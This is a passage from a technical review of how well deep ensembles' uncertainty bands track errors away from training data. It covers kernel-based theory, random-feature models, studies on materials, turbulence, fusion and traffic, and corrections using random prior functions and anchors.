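| Interaction | Different kernels act on different starting functions | No | Halves |
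| Correlation | The starting-function part varies together with the others | No | Halves |

The measured outputs thus affect the width again, through the kernel part. This part grows with the square of the outputs, so halving their unit doubles every number and quadruples the kernel part, while the other three parts stay the same. Since the parts have different patterns, rescaling the outputs can change the band's shape as well as its size.

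Kobayashi and colleagues plotted these patterns for 300 networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 512 units. The training points formed a star, with an output of 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The starting-function part followed the distance to the training points, the kernel part followed the angle to them, and the interaction depended on both. An ensemble's band combines these patterns, which helps explain how it can widen smoothly with distance and also have wedges that seem unrelated to that widening.

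Neither main part is consistently better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one test, researchers trained ensembles of ten image networks on 1,000 small photographs and measured how often an unfamiliar image received a higher variance than a familiar one. Chance would give 50%. Removing the starting functions raised the figure from 53% to 57% for pictures of house numbers but lowered it from 81% to 69% for pictures of scenes.

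The proof covers networks with one hidden layer. Kobayashi and colleagues extend it to deeper networks with an informal argument, and to ordinary training by assuming that the kernel changes very little while the network learns. Their experiments agree with both extensions, but mostly on small data sets.

### A comparison with a larger model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) explain the spread differently in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature models, which are networks with a fixed, random hidden layer, so training changes only the output weights. A model with D hidden units, or features, and N training points is overparameterised if D is larger than N. Many sets of output weights then fit the data exactly, and training that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

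Their central theorem is that, under mild conditions, the average prediction of infinitely many such models, each with its own random features, equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The members' variance around this average therefore measures how much we should expect a member's prediction to change if we replaced that member with an infinitely large model.

The spread need not be a good measure of the distance between the prediction and the true curve. If small and large models all continue the same wrong trend into a region without data, the prediction changes little with model size and the spread is small, however large the error.

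These models have no random starting function because their output weights start from zero. All their disagreement comes from differences between their features, much like the kernel part in the previous table, and it disappears as D grows. In ordinary networks, the leftover starting function that He and colleagues describe remains even at infinite width, so the model-size interpretation explains only part of a deep ensemble's spread.

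If the features are Gaussian, the variance has a simple form:

Var[f(x)] = s²(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1).

Here s²(x) is the noise-free posterior variance of a Gaussian process whose kernel k is the average product of a feature's values at two inputs, and K is the matrix of k's values at pairs of training points. The remaining factor is the same at every x, so the band has the same shape as the posterior's, and a single calibration factor can correct its size. With 6 training points and 200 features, outputs typical of the prior make yᵀK⁻¹y about 6. The remaining factor is then 6/193, or 0.031, and the spread is its square root, 18%, times the posterior's. A calibration factor of 5.7 would correct the spread at every x.

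The simple form doesn't hold for ReLU features, because they aren't Gaussian. If there are more training points than the model has inputs, a ReLU feature's values at those points generally determine its value everywhere else. This can make the remaining factor vary with x.

Dern and colleagues tested this with 6 slightly noisy points from a sine curve, placed at random between −5 and 5. Each model had 200 ReLU features and an extra input of 1 as a bias. They calculated the variance from 20,000 models, which reduced the relative standard error of the spread to about 0.5%. The ensemble variance and the posterior variance still varied in clearly different ways across the range. They found similar differences with other random seeds, another activation function and two inputs. Adding more members or applying a calibration factor cannot correct this mismatch.

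This is strong evidence against treating the spread as a rescaled version of that particular posterior, but it doesn't show which of the two bands tracked the error better. The ReLU models also violate one condition of the theorem, because their equations can occasionally lack a unique solution. Dern and colleagues added a tiny penalty on large weights to avoid this, and they note that smooth functions arbitrarily close to ReLU meet the condition.

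Results from ordinary networks partly match the theory. On housing data with 12,000 training examples, ensemble predictions moved closer to those of a single large network as the ensemble members became overparameterised. However, the errors of two large ensembles were more alike than those of an ensemble and a large network, which the theory doesn't predict. Dern and colleagues suspect that the large networks were less stable to train, but they didn't investigate further.

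In earlier work on image classification, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar overall accuracy. For each image, they measured how much each improved on a single small network, using the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble's improvement on an image, averaged over its members, exactly equals the variance of their predictions, so these correlations directly support the capacity interpretation, though not for regression.

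### Larger networks that disagree less

If part of the spread measures the effect of making the model larger, that part should shrink in models that are already large. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, using wider layers each time. Accuracy stayed about the same as the layers widened, but the members disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images of clothing. Their disagreement still became slightly better at separating the two kinds of image, so a smaller spread can still rank inputs usefully.

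Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already works like an ensemble, because its layers average many internal signals. A regression example with four training points from a sine curve shows the effect of such averaging. Kirsch built ten ensembles and treated each one's average as a single prediction. As the ensembles grew from 1 to 64 networks, the disagreement between the averages almost disappeared, even in regions without data, as expected when each average includes more independent members.

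Kirsch also extracted ten different smaller networks from one wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. This result is consistent with the explanation, which Kirsch presents only as a hypothesis. The missing disagreement could also come from the parts of the variance that shrink with width in Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis, although their formula assumes training on squared error and Kirsch's networks were trained to classify.

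Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide members would all learn the same function. The formula from He et al. contradicts this for training on squared error, because the members share only the fitted mean. They agree completely only if nothing remains of their starting functions, for example because those functions were zero.

Some designs make members' predictions more similar for other reasons, as with the graph networks in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*. In all these cases, a narrower band doesn't mean the data have become more informative. If an ensemble of wider networks gives a narrower band in the gap of the running example, it has still learned from only eight points.

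### Can the ensemble still approximate a posterior?

Several researchers think that the lack of an exact posterior matters less than these results suggest. Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, whom He and colleagues cite, argued that deep ensembles approximate the average over a posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, gives a reason. The posterior over a large network's weights has many separate peaks, and an ensemble's members are a collection of them. A few members from different peaks could represent the range of plausible curves better than a careful description of the region around a single peak.

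*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) connects the two methods differently, through empirical Bayes, which uses the data to help choose the prior instead of fixing it in advance. If we can choose any prior that makes the observed outputs as probable as possible, we can put all of its probability on the weight settings that fit best, which are the kind that training finds. An ensemble is then formally Bayesian, but we can't use a prior that contains only the trained members to check whether they disagree by the right amount in a gap in the data.

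Abe and colleagues neither accept nor reject the Bayesian reading, but they warn against treating the members as true samples from a posterior. Among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, they found that the members disagreed no more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, whereas an exact posterior in their comparison showed more variance on unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg classify deep ensembles as non-Bayesian.

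The more favourable view is also compatible with the theorems, because they cover only simplified networks. In the infinite-width limit the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, and in a random-feature model the hidden layer is not trained. Practical networks adapt their hidden layers to the data, are often trained with large steps, and may stop training before the training error reaches zero. Each of these differences could move the spread closer to a useful posterior or further from it, and neither theory predicts which.

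In the two-input example, the ensemble's variance was very close to a posterior variance, so the approximation can be good. The prior is more open to doubt. It depends on the activation function, the biases and the scale of the starting weights. Users often take these settings from a software library, whose developers chose them to make training work well, without regard to f. For wide networks, plotting the outputs of twenty or so untrained networks over the range of interest shows roughly what this prior looks like. If those curves are far too flat, too steep or too closely tied to x = 0 to be plausible guesses at f, there is little reason to trust the band in a gap, even if the ensemble approximates its posterior well.

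## Testing a band outside the training data

Theory doesn't settle whether an ensemble's band has the right width in a region without data, so anyone who relies on the band there has to test it. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this because researchers usually pick the test points at random and report averages over all of them. Both choices can hide uneven widths.

### How random test points and averages hide uneven widths

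The most common benchmark uses ten real data sets. Researchers train on a random 90% of the points in each, test on the other 10%, and average the results over 20 such splits. A random test point usually has training points close by. In the running example, every training point has a neighbour 0.1 away, so removing one at random and predicting its output tests the band only 0.1 from the data, whereas the centre of the gap is 0.35 away.

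Averaging coverage over all the test points can also hide an error that they would reveal if each end of the range were checked separately. Suppose the average prediction's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 at both ends. A correct 90% band then has a half-width of 0.49 at each end. A band with a half-width of 1.15 on the left and 0.38 on the right covers almost 100% of the true values on the left and 80% on the right. With equally many test points on each side, its average coverage matches the stated 90%, even though it is three times as wide on the left as on the right and the errors are equally spread on both sides. Choosing a calibration factor to reach 90% average coverage would produce these same widths.

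Data noise can hide errors in model uncertainty too. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the true model uncertainty is 0.1, leaving out the model uncertainty lowers the coverage of a 90% interval for new measurements only to about 89%. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) demonstrated this with 100 data sets simulated from a known curve, comparing dropout with an ensemble of 50 networks trained on resampled data. Both methods' intervals for new measurements had close to the stated coverage in every simulation. But their 80% intervals for the curve itself contained the curve every time at some inputs and hardly ever at others.

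In another of their tests, the training inputs formed two clusters with few points between them. The 80% intervals for new measurements covered 83.1% of the test points for dropout and 86.8% for the resampled ensemble, so dropout looked slightly better because its coverage was closer to 80%. But dropout's intervals for the curve were narrower where data were scarce than where they were plentiful. The resampled ensemble's intervals were wider where data were scarce, as they should be. Neither method is a standard deep ensemble, but average coverage would be just as misleading for one.

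### Comparing error and width at each distance

The easiest improvement is to group the test points by their distance from the nearest training point and compare the typical error in each group with the typical spread, which requires no new training. On noise-free data, the ratio of error to spread should stay near 1. If it rises with distance, the band widens too slowly.

The groups should also separate different regions, or uneven widths will cancel out again. If the typical error is 0.4 at both ends of the range and the spread is 0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the average spread is 0.4. The ratio of error to spread is then 1 for the two ends combined, which looks perfect, but 0.67 on the left and 2 on the right.

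With several inputs, the result depends on the choice of distance. The Mahalanobis distance is common. It measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the scales of the inputs and the correlations between them. This distance can be small even inside a gap in the data. In the running example, the middle of the gap is x = 0, which is also the centre of the training data, so its distance is zero.

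Comparing by distance also requires test points far from the training data, and a random split supplies few of them.

### Holding out a whole region

A stronger test is to remove a whole region from the training data, train a new ensemble, and compare its band with the removed points. Removing the points with the highest values of one input tests extrapolation, and removing a slice from the middle tests a gap. In the running example, removing the four points on the right would test the band at distances of 0.7 to 1.0 from the nearest remaining point. The removed points also must not be used to choose the network's settings or the calibration factor.

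The most direct test for uneven widths is to remove each end of the training data in turn. If the errors at the two ends are similar but the band's half-widths differ by a factor of three, the band is wrong at one or both ends.

A hundred points removed from one region may provide little more information than one, because errors in a region tend to occur together. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line through the origin, y = ax. Suppose a method gives a perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the slope a. The band contains the whole line if the interval contains the true slope, and otherwise misses it everywhere except at the origin. Coverage in any one data set is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though the method is correct. A result from a single region, good or bad, is weak evidence about a method. Removing several regions in turn helps, but a real data set has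 a limited number of them.

### Simulating data from a known curve

Simulation removes this limit, because we can produce as many data sets as we like and know the true curve everywhere. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a curve and a noise level, and fix a set of test inputs inside and outside the training range.
2. Simulate a training set, train a complete new ensemble on it, and record at each test input whether the band contains the true value.
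3. Repeat this many times and calculate the coverage at each test input separately.

With 100 repetitions, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from 90%. Sluijterman and colleagues summarise the results by squaring the difference between the measured and stated coverage at each input and averaging over the inputs. The band in the earlier example, with 100% coverage on one side and 80% on the other, scores 0.01, while a correct band scores zero.

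The score can rank methods differently from average coverage. On a simulated curve whose noise varied with x, the resampled ensemble's 90% intervals had an average coverage of 86%, closer to the target than dropout's 83%. But dropout had the better squared score, 0.005 compared with 0.011 for the ensemble, which means that coverage at a typical input was off by about 7 percentage points for dropout and 10 for the ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Sluijterman, 2025) devotes a chapter to such simulations.

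In regions without data, a coverage test depends on what changes between simulations. If the true curve stays the same and the data have no noise, only the random starts differ. A large ensemble's average prediction in the gap is then almost the same each time, so the band contains the true value nearly always or nearly never, whatever its width. Drawing a new curve for every simulation, as Heiss and colleagues did with their 200 random networks, avoids this. The coverage at x is then the share of plausible curves that the band contains there. This share depends on which curves count as plausible, so the test still requires a prior.

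### Two simulated functions with opposite results

Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021) ran simulations that come close to this ideal for deep ensembles. Their true functions were weighted sums of known terms, such as sine waves, plus noise. A statistician who knows the terms but not the weights can calculate an exact band with 95% coverage at every input. This reference band shows how narrow a correct band could be, but we can't expect a network to match it, because the network also has to learn the terms.

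Each ensemble had 120 members, so sampling error in the spread was only about 6%. The networks used Leaky ReLU, so their curves also end in straight lines. In the main experiment, the networks learned a sum of four sine waves from 50 points between −4 and 4. The researchers drew new noise and retrained all the networks 50 times, then measured coverage at two inputs inside the training range and at x = −5.11, outside it. They repeated this for slower and faster waves.

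Outside the data, the ensembles' spread was large enough to give good and sometimes excessive coverage, while the dropout methods' bands were too narrow. But on another function, a sum of first, second and fourth powers of each input, every neural method, including the ensembles, had poor coverage at the test input outside the data.

The shapes of the two functions probably explain much of this difference. A sum of sine waves stays within fixed limits, so a band that keeps widening will usually contain it. With one input, the other function is 2.5x − 8x² + 0.5x⁴, which rises from −10 at x = −4 to 100 at x = −5. A straight line that continues the slope at −4 reaches only about 52 at x = −5. If all members extrapolate roughly like this, their predictions are all far too low, and their spread doesn't reflect the error. The same method can therefore pass or fail the test depending on the true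 curve's shape outside the data.

### Spread that stops growing while the error increases

The clearest failures come from models that predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Kurniawan and colleagues trained such models on 4,344 of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways, including ordinary deep ensembles with different random starts. The deep ensemble's typical energy error was 6.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on the randomly chosen test arrangements and 5.9 on the training arrangements, so a standard test would not have revealed a problem.

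They then stretched and compressed three crystals in steps, by up to 10% and in some tests 20%, and compared the predictions with new quantum-mechanical calculations. This tests the predictions at increasing distances along a single path. For graphene and graphite, the true energy was within one spread of the prediction near the normal spacing of the atoms. Farther out, the spread grew a little at first, but more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell. All four kinds of ensemble behaved this way. Because the ratio of error to spread changes with distance, multiplying the spread by a single calibration factor cannot correct it everywhere.

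The results for diamond were worse, with most true energies outside the band. When the researchers stretched the crystal, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising. The training set included 759 diamond arrangements, but the surroundings of each atom in them hardly overlapped with those in the test. An input can therefore be unlike the training data even when the training set includes examples from the same category.

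Tanh units saturate when their inputs reach the flat ends of the function, but this doesn't fully explain why the spread levelled off. Most units in the final layer were saturated in the strongly compressed crystal, but many were also saturated near the normal spacing, where the predictions were good. SchNet, a different kind of network, also gave bands that were too narrow, and in some cases its spread levelled off too.

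Kahle and Zipoli tested ensembles of eight on three other materials. They trained the ensembles on arrangements with low energies or temperatures, then tested them on arrangements with both low and higher values. For each material, they found how many times the spread a band had to extend on either side of the prediction to cover 90% of the errors. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread, this multiple would be about 1.6, or about 2 after allowing for the small ensemble.

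| Material | Training data | Most extreme test data | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | Up to 1,000 K | 1,500 K | 14 |
| Liquid water | Quarter with the lowest energies | Quarter with the highest energies | 7.7 |
| Benzene | Sixth with the lowest energies | Sixth with the highest energies | 1.4 |

The bands were roughly seven times too narrow for aluminium and four times too narrow for water, but about right or slightly too wide for benzene. The benzene networks also had a different design, so the difference could come from the material, the network or both. Either way, a calibration factor from one problem can't be relied on for another.

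### An irregular band that matched the errors

A test on turbulence gave a much better result. Flow simulations can't follow every small eddy, so they use a formula, called a closure, for the eddies' average effect. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a known closure that turns two inputs, based on the rates of strain and rotation, into three coefficients. The inputs fall into two regions where the closure behaves differently. They trained the networks on one region and tested them on a grid covering both, then swapped the regions.

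The ensemble had 40 small ReLU networks, trained on squared error. The comparison also included dropout, an exact Gaussian process, an approximate one that takes less compute, and variational inference, which here approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the typical error and the negative log-likelihood, summed over the test points, where lower is better.

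| Method | Error, first region | Likelihood score (millions) | Error, second region | Likelihood score (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | −5.9 | 0.041 | −5.5 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | −3.6 | 0.028 | −4.4 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.021 | −4.1 | 0.059 | 8.8 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | −2.8 | 0.082 | −2.0 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 22,610 |

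The ensemble had the best likelihood in both tests, although the exact Gaussian process was more accurate. Grogan and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles were the best method overall. But the scores seem to combine the training region with the region left out, so good scores inside the training region can easily outweigh bands that are much too narrow outside it. This makes the scores weaker evidence about extrapolation. For example, a test point whose error and predicted standard deviation are both 0.0005, which is plausible inside the training region, adds about −6.2 to the score. A point outside with an error of 0.05 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.02 adds only about 0.1.

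In the maps of error and spread for models trained on the second region, the largest errors were not at the inputs farthest from the training data. The ensemble's spread followed this pattern better than the other methods' widths, which increased with distance. An irregular band can therefore contain information about where predictions are poor that a smooth band widening with distance can miss. With 40 members, the pattern in the spread is also less likely to be due to chance than with five.

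Even so, the ensemble's band was too narrow along the edge of the training region. When the researchers trained on the first region, the band was also too narrow in the region they had left out. They judged by eye how well the spread matched the error, and the evidence for that match comes from only two splits of one known function.

### Predicting for an unfamiliar machine

Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, tested five-member ensembles on plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. The plasma can drift up or down, and each network predicts how fast the drift grows. The training data came from an existing machine, Alcator C-Mod, and from simulated plasmas for a newer one, SPARC. A slow physics program computed all the true values, so they had no measurement noise. The researchers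 used Student's multiplier for five members and no calibration factor.

| Test data | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, very elongated or high-pressure plasmas | 81.4% | 88.7% |

Kumar and colleagues call the last group the extrapolation region, but they split the data by experiment and scenario, so the training set could have included similar plasmas. The data in this group test the band on unusual inputs. Coverage was 9 percentage points below the stated level, which is a moderate failure compared with the failures for carbon and aluminium.

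The spread was a good indicator of which predictions were worse. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the smallest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the largest. The spread also increased with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

If errors are normally distributed, their average size is about 80% of the standard deviation. Every spread in the highest quarter was above 25, so the average error there would have been above 20 if the widths were correct. These bands were, if anything, too wide. With only five members, some spreads are too large by chance, and selecting the largest spreads favors those cases. But coverage of the unusual plasmas was too low, so some of their bands must have been too narrow.

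A further test left a whole machine, SPARC, out of the training data. The researchers trained one model on C-Mod alone and another on both machines, then tested both on SPARC plasmas whose main parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. Without SPARC data, the average error was 18.7 instead of 8.1 (2.3 times as large), and the average spread was 24.3 instead of 7.6 (3.2 times as large). The ensemble's spread thus grew at least as much as its error on the unfamiliar machine, and on average it was about right for errors of that size.

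A simple alarm, which flagged a plasma if the spread was more than twice its average on familiar data, was less reliable. It caught 67% of the SPARC plasmas when the model had been trained without data from that machine. The researchers therefore describe the spread as a warning signal and not a guarantee.

### Networks whose members hardly disagree

Graph networks trained from different random starts can make almost identical predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* includes a test on traffic speeds in a road network. The model is given the speeds at some locations and predicts them at others, so the unmeasured stretches of road are like gaps in the training data. The ensemble had five networks, each with a noise output. The control predicted the same value and spread everywhere, using the average and standard deviation of the known speeds.

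| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant but had a much worse likelihood, because its bands were too narrow. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured locations, where it should have been lowest. The Gaussian process became more uncertain away from the measurements, as expected. It had an advantage because its kernel assumes that speed varies smoothly along roads, which is true of traffic.

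The likely cause is that each layer of these networks combines the values at a location with those of its neighbours, which smooths out differences. The paper proves an upper limit on the spread that links it to this smoothing. In other tests, ensembles of ten members gave practically the same results as ensembles of five. On two data sets with deliberately shifted test points, the ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed as small as before or shrank.

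### Finding bad locations and recognising unfamiliar cases

An engineer with a new car design may use the spread to decide whether to trust the network's prediction at all or run a full simulation. The engineer may also use it to find the parts of the car's surface where the predictions are least reliable. The spread can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tests uncertainty estimates outside the training data. Networks trained on the airflow around cars with sloping backs had to predict it for saloons and estates, and those trained on aircraft wings were tested at angles to the airflow beyond the training range. On the car data, deep ensembles, dropout and a Gaussian process all generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger. After rescaling on held-out cars, their intervals had close to the stated coverage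 on other cars of the kind used in training. The best method depended on the data set and the question.

Good results at these tasks don't imply that the spread will widen for an unfamiliar car, because all members could make the same mistake about the airflow behind an estate. The Gaussian process can also fail to detect an unfamiliar car, because it measures distance between features that a network has learned, not between the cars themselves. If the network gives an estate nearly the same features as a familiar car, the Gaussian process's uncertainty will barely increase. In the published example, however, its uncertainty was highest for estates and was concentrated around the rear of the car, where the shapes differ.

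### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement arises because some results concern how well the bands rank predictions by error, while others concern whether the widths are correct. A band that is exactly ten times too narrow at every input still ranks the predictions perfectly from best to worst. The fusion study's most favourable results concern ranking, while the harshest results for aluminium concern width. Bands can also rank poorly. For aluminium at 1,500 K, selecting the predictions with the largest spread increased the typical error only slightly, so Kahle and Zipoli saw little benefit over choosing at random. The selection worked better for water.

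The result also depends on how far the test inputs are from the training data. In the test that left out a machine, the SPARC plasmas had main parameters within C-Mod's range, whereas the carbon test continued until the crystals were far from anything in the training data. An ensemble's spread can respond correctly to a moderate shift and fail on a larger one, as it did for graphene. A test therefore supports the band only up to the distances it covers, and only for curves that behave similarly there.

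The inputs can also limit how much the networks disagree. The turbulence networks had just two inputs, and the researchers took their logarithms, which brought very large and very small values closer together. Models of atoms receive a summary of each atom's surroundings, and graph networks repeatedly average neighbouring values. If such a step makes an unfamiliar input look familiar, every member receives the same misleading information. The activation function also affects how the members extrapolate beyond the data. The ReLU networks for turbulence did better than the tanh networks for carbon, as one might expect from how the two functions behave at large inputs, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

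Ensemble size explains little of the difference between these results. The carbon ensembles had 100 members and failed badly, while the fusion ensemble had five and did fairly well. But the fusion results are averages over many plasmas, so they don't show that five members are enough for correct widths at individual inputs. None of these studies compared the widths in two empty regions at the same distance from the data, which is needed to test for the unevenness seen in Heiss and colleagues' plots.

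## Adding random functions or anchors to the members

In an ordinary deep ensemble, the members' disagreement away from the data is a by-product of training. One family of corrections lets the user set it in advance by choosing a distribution of random functions or random weights. Each member gets its own draw from this distribution and keeps it wherever the training points don't override it.

### What resampling cannot supply

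Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed the simplest version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and needs to recognise which actions it knows little about, but one of their examples is plain regression with eleven training points, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The output is 0 at the first ten points and 5 at the last. An ordinary ensemble of small ReLU networks fitted all eleven points and had almost no spread anywhere. An ensemble trained on resampled data had a wide band to the right of the data and almost none to the left.

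Resampling makes the band lopsided. About 35% of resampled copies leave out the point at x = 1, so some members learn a curve that is zero everywhere and others learn one that rises to 5. On the left, every copy contains only zeros, so all the members continue at zero. The jump may justify a somewhat wider band on the right, but the zeros on the left don't prove that the curve stays at zero beyond −1. Osband and colleagues make the same point about rewards: if a program has only ever received zero reward, resampling will never make it predict a positive one.

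### A fixed random function in each member

Their remedy gives member m the prediction

fₘ(x) + βpₘ(x).

Here pₘ is a network with fixed random weights, called a prior function, and β sets its scale. Training adjusts only fₘ, so that fₘ + βpₘ fits the measured outputs. Each member has to learn a different fₘ to cancel its own βpₘ at the training points. Away from those points, the two parts need not cancel, so the members can disagree even if all the measured outputs are zero.

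For linear models, this procedure gives exactly the right band. Suppose the unknown function is a line a + bx, where a and b have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The only measurement is y = 2 at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.25. It gives information about a but not b, so by Bayes' rule a has a posterior mean of 1.6 and variance of 0.2, and b keeps its prior distribution. The posterior variance of the line at x is therefore 0.2 + x².

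To get the same result from an ensemble, each member draws a random line ã + b̃x from the prior and a noisy copy ỹ of the measurement, using the same noise variance of 0.25. It then trains a second line, c + dx, to minimize

(ỹ − ã − c)² + 0.25(c² + d²).

The factor 0.25 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The solution is c = 0.8(ỹ − ã) and d = 0, so the member's prediction is 0.2ã + 0.8ỹ + b̃x. Over many members, this prediction has mean 1.6 and variance 0.04 + 0.16 + x², which is the posterior variance. Resampling a single point always returns the same point, so with the usual penalty on large weights, every member of a resampled ensemble would learn the flat line 1.6, and the band would have zero width everywhere.

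Osband and colleagues prove that the match is exact for every model that is linear in its weights, if the prior and the noise are Gaussian. The proof relies on the fact that adding two such functions is the same as adding their weights, and that the best weights are a linear function of the random draws, so Gaussian draws produce Gaussian results. Neither is true of a deep network. The values of fₘ between the training points depend on its design and training, and if they happen to cancel pₘ there too, the disagreement disappears. Osband and colleagues call the linear result a sanity check and offer no guarantee for deep networks.

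### Pulling weights towards random anchors

Anchoring puts the random draw into the weights instead. It builds on a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero during training. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pull each member's weights towards that member's own random values, called anchors. For constant noise of variance σ², member m minimizes

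Σ (error at each training point)² + Σᵢ (σ²/sᵢ²)(wᵢ − aᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is a weight, aᵢ is its anchor and sᵢ² is the prior variance from which the anchor came. An earlier version, *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018), used the starting weights themselves as anchors. Pearce and colleagues found that drawing the two separately worked better. Pulling every member towards zero makes them too similar, and using no penalty leaves out the prior altogether.

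Anchoring makes the band too narrow at the data because it doesn't add noise to the measured outputs. In the line example, each member becomes 0.2ã + 1.6 + b̃x, with variance 0.04 + x².

| Method | Spread at x = 0 | Spread at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.45 | 3.03 |
| Prior function and noisy outputs | 0.45 | 3.03 |
| Anchors | 0.20 | 3.01 |
| Resampling, penalty towards zero | 0 | 0 |

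Pearce and colleagues prove that anchoring generally underestimates the variance if the posterior over the weights is Gaussian. They also prove that anchoring gives the exact variance for weights that affect predictions elsewhere but not at any training point, such as the slope b. A ReLU network has similar weights, because a hidden unit that is off at every training point has an output weight that affects predictions only outside the range of the data. The approximation is therefore best far from the data, where ordinary ensembles cause the most concern, although most weights in a real network are only partly determined by the data.

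For wide ReLU networks, the exact posterior can be calculated on small data sets. On the Boston housing data, anchored ensembles came closer to this posterior as the networks became wider and more were added, though a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units. On the ten standard data sets, anchoring improved the likelihood score (lower is better) most where the noise was lowest. Anchored ensembles scored 0.37 on the yacht data and 0.96 on the energy data, compared with 1.18 and 1.38 for the published deep ensemble. They often scored slightly worse on noisier data, where the deep ensemble's noise output gave it an advantage. The test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so these scores are weak evidence about regions without training data.

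Prior functions and anchors are equivalent for linear models but can behave very differently in deep networks. In Osband and colleagues' reinforcement learning tasks, adding prior functions helped greatly, while pulling weights towards their random starting values had little effect. They suggest that a penalty spread over thousands of weights only weakly constrains the function those weights compute. Starting weights also have to make training work well, so they are poorly suited to expressing beliefs about the unknown function.

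### Adding the variance that wide networks lack

An ordinary prior function doesn't give an exact posterior even in the infinite-width limit. As explained earlier, the starting functions there have covariance k, while training follows the neural tangent kernel Θ, which equals k plus a contribution from the weights before the final layer. He and colleagues therefore add a function whose covariance is exactly that contribution:

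1. Draw the member's starting weights as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set those in its final layer to zero.
3. At each input x, calculate the derivative of the starting network's output with respect to every weight. Multiply each derivative by the matching number from the second set and add up the products. The result is δ(x).
4. Train the network so that f(x) + δ(x) fits the data, without ever changing δ.

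The second set of weights is independent and, in the scaling used for the limit, has variance 1. The covariance between δ(x) and δ(x′) is therefore the product of the derivatives at x and x′ with respect to each weight before the final layer, summed over those weights. This sum is the earlier layers' part of Θ, which equals Θ − k. In the limit, δ is also independent of the starting function, whose covariance is k, so adding δ to that function gives a total covariance of Θ.

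Replacing k by Θ in the covariance formula for trained networks makes three of its four terms equal in size when x′ = x. One is positive and two are negative, which leaves

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x).

This is the noise-free posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. For noisy data, He and colleagues also add noise to the measured outputs and pull the weights towards their starting values, as in the linear case. The method stores three sets of weights per member instead of one, but it adds little training time because δ is fixed and needs to be calculated only once at each training point.

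They prove that, in this limit, the new band is never narrower than the standard one at any input. We can see why by writing out the trained member:

q(x)y + [f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X)] + [δ(x) − q(x)δ(X)].

The first two terms are the ordinary trained network. The last bracket is what remains of the added function after training. It is independent of the rest, so its variance adds to the standard variance. Its mean is zero, so the average prediction doesn't change. This result requires an unlimited number of members. With five, the new band can by chance be narrower than the standard one at some inputs.

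The added function changes both the shape and the size of the band. In the earlier example with two inputs, one hidden layer and one noise-free training point, the formulas give the following spreads, relative to the spread of ordinary networks before training.

| Angle from the training point | Standard ensemble | With the added function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
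| 90° | 0.96 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The band widens everywhere, but by the largest proportion near the training point, so no single calibration factor would turn one band into the other. Whether the wider band is better depends on the problem, and He and colleagues say that nobody can know this in general, because a model's assumptions are never exactly right.

### Two clusters and a year of flights

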